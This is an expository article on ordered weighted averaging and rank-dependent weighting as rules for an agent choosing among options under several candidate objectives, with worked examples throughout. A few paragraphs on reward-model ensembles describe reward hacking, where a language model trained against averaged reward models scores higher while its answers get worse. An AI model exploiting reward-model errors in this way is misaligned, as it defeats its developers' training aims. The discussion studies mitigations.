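# Ordered weighted averaging and rank-dependent weights across candidate objectives

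## Choosing when there are several candidate objectives

Ordered weighted averaging (OWA) is a family of rules for combining several scores of the same option into one number. An ordinary weighted average gives each source of scores, such as price or safety, its own weight. OWA sorts the scores from worst to best and weights each one by its position, regardless of its source. Decision analysts use OWA to combine criteria, and economists use closely related rules to compare distributions of welfare among people. An artificial agent could use OWA to choose between options when it has several objectives, or when nobody is sure which objective it should have.

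### Options as rows, objectives as columns

A decision of this kind can be set out in a table, which the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, calls a performance matrix. Each row describes an option, and each column shows how the options perform on one criterion. In the manual's example, a household compares seven toasters on price, three features that a toaster may have or lack, evenness of toasting and number of drawbacks. Entries in different units, such as pounds, ticks and stars, cannot be added together, so the analyst converts every entry to a score, often between 0 and 100, gives each criterion a weight and takes the weighted average of each row.

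An agent now takes the place of the household. It has three options, A, B and C, and three candidate accounts of what it ought to pursue, H1, H2 and H3. Each account is a value hypothesis, a function that scores every option. We also assume that the scores share a scale, so that a 4 under H1 is exactly as good as a 4 under H3. This is a strong assumption for real moral theories or learned objectives.

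| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 7 | 6.33 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 4 |

No option is at least as good as another in every column, so the agent cannot discard any option without weighing one hypothesis against another.

The standard method is averaging. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis being correct, which MacAskill and Ord (2020) write as a number between zero and one in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the corresponding hypothesis, adds up the row, and chooses the option with the highest total. Where the hypotheses are moral theories, philosophers call this total the option's expected choiceworthiness. With a credence of one third in each hypothesis, the totals are 7 for A, 6.33 for B and 4.33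 for C, so the agent picks A.

Choosing the option most likely to be best cannot separate A from B, since each is best or joint best under two of the three hypotheses. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with a drug that will relieve it but not cure it, or with one of two other drugs. One of those cures it completely and the other kills the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, the first drug is worth 90 for certain and each of the others has an expected value of 0. The doctor should therefore prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three.

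Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest. The rows of the same table have worst scores of 0, 3 and 4, so maximin picks C.

B comes second under both rules. Its average is two thirds of a point below A's, and its minimum is one point below C's. If the credence in H2 stays at one third, raising the credence in H3 from one third to just 0.375 makes the averages of A and B equal. C never has the highest average, whatever the credences. To beat A, it needs a credence in H3 greater than the credence in H2 plus twice the credence in H1, and by then B is ahead of it. So an agent that chooses C must care about something other than the average.

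### What a column can stand for

Each column in the toaster table is a criterion. Price and evenness of toasting both matter to the household, so doing badly on either makes a toaster worse. No one expects to learn later that only one of them was the true criterion.

A column can also stand for a stakeholder, a person or group whose welfare the option affects. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study a public health programme whose staff can contact only some of its beneficiaries at a time. One way of scoring policies might favour older people and another people on low incomes. Kim and colleagues combine the stakeholders' results with a family of formulas that runs from the plain average, which they call utilitarian, to the minimum, which they call egalitarian. When the columns are stakeholders, they all apply at once. If the scores in the running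 example were three people's welfare, choosing A would certainly leave the third person with 0.

When the columns are value hypotheses, we assume that exactly one of them is right, but the agent does not know which. An agent that picks A achieves 12 if H1 is correct and 0 if H3 is correct. The values listed under the incorrect hypotheses describe gains and losses that nobody experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent in that position has any reason to follow a rule designed to be fair to people.

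The arithmetic is the same whichever reading applies. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on automated telecommunications networks, notes that weights on objectives can also serve as a probability distribution over them. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) match concepts from social choice to concepts from moral uncertainty. Individuals correspond to moral theories, individual utility to choiceworthiness, and utilitarianism to the maximization of expected choiceworthiness. They note that people usually count equally, whereas theories can have different credences, so each theory's scores need to be weighted in proportion to its credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, extend the comparison by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026) instead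 uses moral credences as a proxy for the share of people in a group who favour each theory. Under that assumption, a credence of 0.3 means that 30% of the group favours the theory, and the theory's column represents both a hypothesis and the people who favour it.

Learned objectives only loosely fit the reading of candidate objectives as rival hypotheses. Engineers often train several models to predict the same human judgments, which makes the models similar to rival hypotheses, but all of them may be wrong.

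### Reward functions, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy specifies the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. The return is the total reward the agent collects over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy's expected return is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities under that policy.

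With several reward functions, the return becomes a list of totals, one for each function, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) sets out formally. In the options-by-objectives table, the rows are now policies, the columns are reward functions, and each cell holds that policy's expected return under that reward function. The main practical difference is that there are far too many policies to list, so a training algorithm has to search for the best one.

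In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built an agent that has to choose from a table like this one. The agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and uses it to form a probability distribution over possible true reward functions. They note that the most straightforward approach is to maximize expected reward under this distribution, but their agent instead draws a sample of reward functions and plans the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

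### Why an agent might want something in between

Averaging can go wrong because objectives contain errors and an agent searches for high scores. Option A's row total is only two points higher than B's, 21 against 19. If H1 overstates A by three points, A's true average is 6 and B should have won. That would be bad luck with three options, but with millions of policies, some almost certainly have a wildly inflated score in one column, and a search for the highest average tends to find them.

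Researchers have seen this happen when training language models. Developers collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and train the language model to score well on it. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a much larger model's scores as the true measure of quality. In the harder version of the test, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. With the noisy labels, true quality eventually fell as they generated more answers if they combined the five scores by averaging, but not if they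 took the minimum. One reward model that overrates a bad answer can raise the average, whereas the minimum stays low as long as at least one of the five does not overrate it. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same weakness in averaging, finding that optimizing the average quickly leads to answers that some of the models overrate but others do not.

There is still a good argument for averaging, because errors in different directions cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem about how fast the average of several reward models approaches the true reward, and shows that the closer it gets, the more of the gain from training carries over to the true reward. But neither rule helps against an error that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that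 disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because all the models were built from the same language model.

Maximin has a different defect, because it ignores nearly all the scores in the table. It picks C over B because C's lowest score is 4 and B's is 3, and it would still pick C if B's scores under H2 and H3 were both raised to 100. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect answer a high score and two a low one. If those scores are 10 and 0, the average is still 8 despite the warning from the two low scores. The minimum is 0, and would still be 0 if nine of the ten models had given low scores. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the minimum suits a designer who expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. They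 also cite experiments in which the minimum did worse than the average when the models were few or too alike. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, using the minimum reduced performance only slightly, so the loss from such caution evidently varies from case to case.

The right amount of caution depends on the task. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a self-driving car and a robot vacuum cleaner. The car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, though if it is too cautious it may never merge onto a busy motorway. The vacuum cleaner faces much less risk from an unfamiliar pattern on the floor, and if it plans for the worst possible reward function, it may avoid cleaning a patch of red flooring because the patch could be lava. Neither averaging nor maximin has a parameter for adjusting the level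 of caution.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), current guidance for British officials, warns that good scores can compensate for poor ones in an average, and suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion. But a minimum rejects an option that falls just short of it, however well that option scores elsewhere. In the running example, a minimum of 1 in every column removes A and leaves B, while a minimum of 3.5 removes both. The agent has to choose the minimum before it has compared anything.

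Coste and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores. Hahami and colleagues object that a strong penalty can push an option below its own lowest score. For example, A's variance is 26, so a penalty of half the variance lowers its average of 7 to −6, although A scores at least 0 under every hypothesis. *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives* (2020) avoids this by blending the average and the worst case, with one parameter setting the weight of each. That paper also lets the agent randomize, which can change the maximin choice. A lottery that picks B with probability 3/4 and A with probability 1/4 has expected scores of 5.25, 9 and 5.25, so its lowest is above C's lowest of 4. Without randomization, ordered weighted averaging can rank B first with suitable weights.

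Any rule that gives extra weight to the worst result can favor different hypotheses when evaluating different options. In the table, A does worst under H3 and B does worst under H1, so the extra weight falls on H3 when the agent evaluates A and on H1 when it evaluates B. An agent that believed more strongly in H3 would instead give H3 the same extra weight in both rows. With a credence of one half in H3 and a quarter in each of the others, A averages 5.25 and B averages 6.5. With the half on H1 instead, A averages 8.25 and B averages 5.5. No single set of credences can produce weights that change from row to row, so whoever proposes such a rule has to justify the extra weight on other grounds.

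## Ordered weighted averaging

Ronald Yager introduced ordered weighted averaging in 1988 for decisions that involve several criteria. *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014* (Emrouznejad and Marra, 2014) restates the problem, in which an option has a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion and the decision maker must combine these scores into one overall judgement. If the option must satisfy every criterion, the minimum is a natural choice, since it is high only when all the scores are high. If satisfying any one criterion is enough, the maximum works. Many real requirements lie between "all" and "at least one", and Yager's family of rules covers that range, including the ordinary average. The idea spread widely, especially in computer science. *A Bibliometric Review of the Ordered Weighted Averaging Operator* (Figuerola-Wischke, Merigó and colleagues, 2024) counted 2,191 publications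 on it between 1988 and 2022.

### Definition and worked example

The agent first sorts an option's n scores from worst to best and writes them as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎. The designer supplies n rank weights, w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1 and are never negative. The value of the option is then

w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎.

Suppose the designer applies the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to every option's sorted list. Option A's list is 0, 9, 12, so its value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.1. B's list is 3, 7, 9, which gives 5.4, and C's is 4, 4, 5, which gives 4.2. The agent picks B, which came second under both averaging and maximin.

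In the sorted lists, B is 3 points ahead of A in the worst position, 2 points behind in the middle and 3 points behind at the top. B therefore beats A whenever 3w₁ is greater than 2w₂ + 3w₃. Here 3w₁ is 1.5 and 2w₂ + 3w₃ is 1.2, so B wins. Against C, B is 1 point behind in the worst position but 3 and 4 points ahead in the middle and top positions. C can win only if the worst score carries more than three quarters of the weight.

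Sources list the weights in different orders. Yager lists them best first, so his weights have to be reversed for the formula above. Sha, Xu and Yin (2018), in *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators*, also list them best first, whereas Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, lists them worst first. The order can change even within a series of blog posts. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), which applies the same formula to possible states of the world that have no probabilities, sorts from worst to best, and its sequel, *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), sorts from best to worst. Using the wrong order can change which option wins. If the agent read 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as best-first weights, the values of A, B and C would be 8.7, 7.2 and 4.5, and A would win.

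### Familiar rules as special cases

Several well-known rules are OWA rules with particular weights. The table applies them to the running example.

| Rule | Weights, worst first | Orness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Example weights | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.35 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Hurwicz mix | 0.65, 0, 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.35 |
| Mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.33 | 4.33 |
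| Median | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the Hurwicz mix in 1951 for choices in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The decision maker puts some weight on an option's best score, the rest on its worst score, and none on the scores in between. In the running example, C wins if the weight on the best score is below 0.2, B wins between 0.2 and 0.5, and A wins above 0.5.

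A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest of the hypotheses' scores and averages the others. With five scores, its weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and with three it is the same as the median. Sha and colleagues describe a gentler version, in which the weights follow a bell curve that peaks at the middle position. With three scores, the weights are about 0.24, 0.51 and 0.24. This is meant to reduce the influence of biased judges, whose scores tend to be extreme.

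That purpose fits a panel of judges better than an agent guarding against a bad objective, because trimming removes a single low score, which may be a warning, as well as a single inflated one. In the earlier example of ten reward models, where eight score an answer 10 and two score it 0, dropping one score from each end leaves seven 10s and one 0 and raises the average from 8 to 8.75.

### Orness and its limits

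Yager also defined a number, called orness, that measures how far a set of weights leans towards the best scores. The name refers to "or", since the maximum is high if one score or another is high. For worst-first weights the formula is

orness = Σ wᵢ × (i − 1)/(n − 1).

With three hypotheses, orness multiplies the weights on the worst, middle and best positions by 0, 1/2 and 1, so the example weights have an orness of 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. Equivalently, orness is the value the rule assigns to an option whose scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. It is 0 for the minimum and 1 for the maximum, and for the Hurwicz mix it equals the weight on the best score.

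Rules with the same orness can respond very differently to extreme scores. The mean and the median both have an orness of 0.5. If A's score under H3 were −100 instead of 0, its mean would fall from 7 to about −26, but its median would still be 9.

Low orness does not guarantee protection against disasters. With five hypotheses, a rule that puts all its weight on the second-worst score has an orness of only 0.25 but gives the worst score no weight. A designer who wants that protection also has to check the weight on the worst score.

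### Choosing the weights

Yager's quantifier method derives the weights from a phrase such as "most of the hypotheses". The designer draws a curve Q, where Q(r) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a share r of the hypotheses counts as "most". The curve starts at Q(0) = 0, ends at Q(1) = 1 and never falls. Sha and colleagues give the i-th best of n scores the weight Q(i/n) − Q((i − 1)/n), which is the amount Q gains when one more hypothesis is satisfied.

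Suppose the designer represents "most" by Q(r) = r². One hypothesis out of three then counts as "most" to degree 1/9, two count to degree 4/9 and all three count fully. The successive gains are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the worst-first weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. A, B and C score 4.33, 5 and 4.11, so B wins. Other choices of Q reproduce the standard rules. For "all", Q stays at 0 until r reaches 1, which gives the minimum. For "at least one", Q jumps to 1 as soon as r is above 0, which gives the maximum. The straight line Q(r) = r gives the mean.

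A curve conveniently supplies weights for any number of hypotheses, but the word "most" does not determine which curve to use. If the designer replaces r² with r⁵, which is closer to "nearly all", the worst score gets 87% of the weight and C wins.

The maximum-entropy method starts from a chosen orness instead. The entropy of a set of weights, −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, measures how evenly they are spread. It is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one position has all the weight. Llamazares (2007) credits O'Hagan with proposing to choose, among all the weights with a given orness, those with the highest entropy. This uses the whole list of scores as evenly as the chosen orness allows.

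For three hypotheses and an orness of 0.35, the method gives weights of approximately 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195, each about 0.63 times the one before it. These are almost the same as the example weights, and B wins again. The Hurwicz mix with the same orness has much lower entropy because it gives the middle score zero weight. At an orness of 0.5, the method selects the mean rather than the median. It removes the ambiguity in orness, but the designer still has to decide how cautious the agent should be.

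### The properties of OWA rules

Every OWA rule is symmetric, so exchanging an option's scores between hypotheses leaves its value unchanged. It is also monotonic, meaning raising a score never lowers the value, and idempotent, meaning an option with the same score under every hypothesis has that score as its value. The value always lies between the option's worst and best scores.

If all the weights are positive, raising any score strictly raises the value. With the example weights, raising B's scores under H2 and H3 to 100 increases B's value from 5.4 to 51.5, although it doesn't change B's value under maximin.

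Ordinary averages are additive, meaning that if an agent makes two choices whose scores are added together, the average of the combined scores equals the sum of the separate averages. OWA has this property only for options that rank the hypotheses alike, which Marichal calls comonotonic. B and C qualify, because H1 is worst or joint worst for both and H2 is best for both. Their combined scores are 7, 14 and 11, with a value of 9.6, which is the sum of their separate values, 5.4 and 4.2. A and B rank the hypotheses differently. Their combined scores are 15, 18 and 7, with a value of 11.6, which is more than the sum of their separate values, 10.5. B does well under H3, where A does worst, so the pair is less exposed to any one hypothesis than the options are separately.

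Combining the hypotheses in stages can also change the result. With the r² curve, the weights for two scores are 3/4 and 1/4, worst first. If the agent first combines B's scores of 3 and 9 under H1 and H2, it gets 4.5. If it then replaces both scores with 4.5 and applies the three-hypothesis weights, B's value is 4.78, whereas combining all three original scores at once gives 5. B's value depends on whether someone has already summarized a group of related hypotheses.

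Fodor, Marichal and Roubens proved in *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems* that a rule is an OWA rule if and only if it is symmetric, monotonic and idempotent and meets a fourth condition. This condition applies when we multiply all of an option's scores by the same positive number r and then add amounts t₁ to tₙ, with the smallest amount added to the smallest score and so on. The option's new value must equal r times its old value plus a quantity that depends only on the added amounts.

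B's scores show how the conditions work together. Its sorted list 3, 7, 9 can be built up in layers:

(3, 7, 9) = 3 × (1, 1, 1) + 4 × (0, 1, 1) + 2 × (0, 0, 1).

All the layers rise in the same order, so the rescaling condition lets the agent value them separately and add the results. Idempotence fixes the value of (1, 1, 1) at 1, so the designer only has to choose values for (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) to determine the value of every sorted list. With the example weights, those two values are 0.5 and 0.2, so B is worth 3 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.4.

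By symmetry, the same two numbers apply to every arrangement of the columns, so the weights belong to positions rather than hypotheses. Without symmetry, the value of (0, 1, 1) could depend on which hypothesis had the 0, and the rule would be a general Choquet integral. Monotonicity rules out negative weights.

The theorem also gives the designer a way to choose the weights. The designer can ask what guaranteed score between 0 and 1 would be as good as scoring 1 under two hypotheses and 0 under the third. If the answer is 0.5, then w₁ is 0.5. The answer to the same question about scoring 1 under only one hypothesis is w₃.

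### Unequal credences and repeated hypotheses

Marichal notes that symmetry is reasonable when the criteria are equally important or the scores come from anonymous experts. But an agent may have evidence that favors one value hypothesis over the others. Suppose its credence is 0.98 in H1 and 0.01 in each of the others, and compare A with a reversed option that scores 0, 9 and 12. A's expected score is 11.85 and the reversed option's is 0.21. But every OWA rule gives them the same value, because their sorted scores are identical.

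Choosing different rank weights cannot make the average reflect the agent's credences, because each weight is attached to a position in the ordering, regardless of which hypothesis occupies it. The agent needs a rule that uses both rank weights and credences, and several authors have proposed such rules.

Repeated hypotheses cause problems even for an agent with no reason to favor one hypothesis over another. Suppose the designer lists H1 twice, perhaps because two moral theories with different names agree about every option. The options are the same, but the table now has four columns, so the agent needs four weights. Using the r² curve, these are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from the worst value to the best.

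| Rule | Columns | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank weights from r² | H1, H2, H3 | 4.33 | 5 | 4.11 | B |
| Rank weights from r² | H1, H1, H2, H3 | 5.81 | 4.13 | 4.06 | A |
| Equal-weight mean | H1, H2, H3 | 7 | 6.33 | 4.33 | A |
| Equal-weight mean | H1, H2, H3, H3 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 4.25 | B |

The extra copy of H1 adds a second high score to A's list and a second low score to B's, so the agent switches from B to A. The equal-weight mean has the same defect, because a second copy of H3 switches the agent's choice from A to B.

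The only OWA rules unaffected by repeating a column are the minimum, the maximum and Hurwicz mixes of the two with a fixed weight on the best score. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents a simplified version of a theorem by Hurwicz, which Kenneth Arrow later helped to refine. Suppose that preferences are transitive, favor an option that is better in every state of the world, and do not change when scores are exchanged between states or when two states with identical scores are merged. By the theorem, the decision maker must then be indifferent between any two options with the same worst and best scores. All OWA rules meet the conditions other than the one about merging, so a rule that also meets that one must put no weight on the middle positions.

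This immunity has a price. If B's score of 7 under H3 dropped to 4, B would be worse under one hypothesis and better under none, but its minimum, its maximum and any mix of the two would stay the same. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that the conflict extends beyond OWA. The proof compares options by their scores in different states of the world:

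1. With two states, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good, because they differ only by an exchange of scores.
2. If splitting the second state in two makes no difference, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are also equally good.
3. By another exchange, (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1).
4. It follows that (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1), although (2, 2, 1) is better in the second state and no worse in the others.

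The argument also assumes that preferences are transitive and that adding an option does not change how two existing options compare. Gustafsson finds these assumptions plausible and concludes that any plausible rule for choosing without probabilities must be sensitive to how the decision maker divides up the states. Sensitivity to duplicates is therefore a weak reason to prefer the equal-weight mean to other rank weights, or the reverse.

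A natural remedy is to merge duplicates before applying the rule. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but warns that this would probably produce an enormous number of states. Value hypotheses raise the same difficulty, since two versions of a moral theory that differ slightly on one rare case would count as two columns, so a theory with many such versions would have more influence than a theory with one.

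Ordinary averaging avoids the problem by using credences. An agent that splits H3 into two versions can also split its credence of one third into two sixths, which leaves every option's average unchanged. OWA assigns H3 no quantity that the agent could divide this way.

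## Rank weights that take account of credence

The quantifier curve in the previous section turned a share of the hypotheses into a weight. If the curve instead takes a share of the agent's credence, the rule depends on both how an option's scores rank and how likely the agent thinks each hypothesis is to be correct. An economist, a computer scientist and a philosopher each proposed a version of this rule, for different reasons.

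### Adding up from the worst score

The curve is now a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a decision weight. Like the quantifier curve, it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls.

The agent starts from the option's worst score, because it is certain to do at least that well. It then works up the sorted list. At each step it multiplies the increase in score by r of the probability of doing at least that well, and adds the result to the total. If Pᵢ is the combined credence of the hypotheses in positions i to n, the value of the option is

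x₍₁₎ + r(P₂) × (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎) + … + r(Pₙ) × (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎).

Suppose r(p) = p² and each hypothesis has a credence of one third. Option A scores at least 0 for certain, at least 9 with probability 2/3, and 12 with probability 1/3. Its value is 0 + 9 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/9 = 4.33. B's value is 3 + 4 × 4/9 + 2 × 1/9 = 5, and C's is 4 + 1 × 1/9 = 4.11. B has the highest value, and all three values are the same as those OWA gave with the r² curve.

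Now suppose the credences in H1, H2 and H3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 9 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.6² | 8.37 |
| B | 3 + 4 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.3² | 3.82 |
| C | 4 + 1 × 0.3² | 4.09 |

The choice moves to A because B has its worst score under the hypothesis the agent believes most, while A's score of 0 comes from a hypothesis with a credence of only 0.1. OWA would still pick B, since the sorted scores haven't changed.

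The agent can also calculate a weight for each score, which is r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁) for the score in position i and r(Pₙ) for the best score. With equal credences, the weights are again 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. With the unequal credences, they are 0.19, 0.45 and 0.36 for A but 0.84, 0.07 and 0.09 for B.

### Three versions of the rule

The economist John Quiggin found the rule while trying to correct a model that Jagdish Handa published in 1977. Quiggin (2022) recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that Handa's method of weighting probabilities could favor an option that was worse in every state of the world.

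Squaring each probability separately can lower an option's value when one of its scores rises. An option that scores 10 under two equally likely hypotheses is certain to score 10, so its value is 10. If one of the scores rises to 11, each score has probability 1/2, and the value falls to 10 × 1/4 + 11 × 1/4 = 5.25. Quiggin solved this by making each weight depend on the outcome's rank as well as its probability. The worst score, 10, then counts in full, and the extra point is weighted by the square of its probability, so the value rises to 10 + 1 × 1/4 = 10.25. Wakker's *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance* uses diagrams to argue for the same correction.

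Quiggin was also trying to describe how people think about extreme outcomes. In an example from 1982, a worker's income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000. The worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Each ordinary income is about as unlikely as the prize, but Quiggin thought it reasonable to give the prize a different weight. Quiggin's theory is now called rank-dependent utility. Its weighting function applies to the probability of getting a given outcome or a worse one, so a cautious function is concave in Quiggin's notation and convex in the notation used here. The original axioms required the function to equal 1/2 at a probability of 1/2, which rules out r(p) = p². Later versions dropped this requirement.

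*The Weighted OWA Operator* (Torra, 1997) starts from OWA, which is symmetric and so treats all sources of information as equally reliable. Weighted OWA uses one set of weights for positions and another for sources. The designer draws a curve through the running totals of the rank weights, counted from the best position, and uses it as r. For the example weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the curve passes through 0.2 at one third, 0.5 at two thirds and 1 at the end. If straight lines join these points, the credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give values of 8.97, 4.40 and 4.18, and A wins again. Joining the points differently would change the values somewhat.

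Llamazares objects in *An analysis of some functions that generalizes weighted means and OWA operators* that weighted OWA can give unexpected results. For example, four sensors with reliabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 report 10, 5, 6 and 4. The designer wants to ignore the highest and lowest readings, so the rank weights are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The sensors that report 5 and 6 are equally reliable, which suggests an answer of 5.5. Weighted OWA gives 7.9 because it still assigns the reading of 10 a weight of 0.5.

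The rule has removed a quarter of the total reliability from each end, and the first sensor accounts for half of the total. This seems right for value hypotheses. A hypothesis with a credence of one half is hardly an outlier, and the result of removing whole hypotheses would again depend on how the designer listed them.

The alternatives that Llamazares examines have worse problems. One multiplies each rank weight by the source's reliability and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. With the same sensors, readings of 5.8, 5, 6 and 4 give about 5.57, but raising the first reading to 10 lowers the result to 5.5. Another mixes the weighted average and the OWA value in fixed proportions. When all four sensors are equally reliable, an even mixture gives 3 for readings of 10, 2, 2 and 2, although the OWA rule that ignores the extremes gives 2.

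The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility (REU) in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Easwaran (2026) states in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that REU is formally identical to Quiggin's theory. Quiggin set out to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that choosing this way is rational.

### Splitting a hypothesis changes nothing

OWA can change its choice when the designer lists a hypothesis twice. REU cannot, provided that the copies share the original credence.

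To prove this, suppose the agent replaces a hypothesis with two copies whose credences add up to the original's credence. Each option gets the same score from both copies.

1. In the option's sorted list, the step from one copy to the other has a height of zero, so it adds nothing to the value, whatever weight r gives it.
2. Every step with a height above zero is the same as before. The probability of doing at least that well is also unchanged, since it includes either both copies or neither.
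3. Every term that contributes to the sum is therefore the same, and so is the option's value.

For example, if the agent splits H1 into two copies with credences of one sixth, the weights on A's two scores of 12 are 3/36 and 1/36, which add up to the 1/9 that the single 12 had before the split. A, B and C are still worth 4.33, 5 and 4.11, so B still ranks first.

The reason is that REU depends only on how probable each score is. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) calls such preferences "probabilistically sophisticated". The rule also handles near-duplicates. If a theory is split into versions whose scores are within 0.1 of the original's, an option's value changes by at most 0.1. A theory with many slightly different versions therefore has no more influence than its total credence allows.

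Gustafsson's proof that splitting states causes trouble does not apply to REU, because the proof assumes that exchanging the scores of any two states leaves an option equally good. Suppose the second of two equally likely states splits in half, so that the three states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The option (1, 2, 2) scores 2 with probability 1/2. Exchanging its first and third scores gives (2, 2, 1), which scores 2 with probability 3/4, so REU ranks it higher.

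### Caution about probabilities and caution about amounts

A convex risk function r gets steeper as the probability p rises. The weight on a hypothesis is how much r rises over that hypothesis's share of the credence. The hypotheses with the worst scores occupy the shares closest to p = 1, where r is steepest, so they get more weight than their credence, while those with the best scores get less.

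The slope of p² rises from 0 to 2, so no score's weight can exceed twice its credence. This makes p² much milder than maximin, where weights don't depend on credence. With r(p) = p⁵, the limit is five times. A concave curve shifts weight toward the best scores.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a dull job for a risky start-up. The job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a utility of 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29 and 7 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the job. Under REU with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10, so the person stays. With the concave function r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88, so the person leaves.

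Standard expected utility theory instead explains caution with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. A concave utility function describes the first person well, but the second person's utility is linear, and the caution comes from r. With r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 cups.

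The two kinds of caution lead to different choices when the stakes grow. The encyclopedia cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about an expected utility maximizer who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. An agent with linear utility and r(1/2) = 0.47 also refuses the small bet, which it values at −100 + 210 × 0.47 = −$1.30, but it accepts the large one if the gain is more than about $1,128.

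For value hypotheses, this is a reason to put the caution in the risk function r. The scores already measure how good an option is if a hypothesis is correct. The risk function leaves them unchanged, while applying a concave function would alter them, for example by making A's 12 under H1 less than three times as good as a 4.

### Related measures of risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average score over the worst outcomes that together have probability α. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) gives it as a well-known example of a rank-dependent rule. When higher scores are better, its risk function is 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1.

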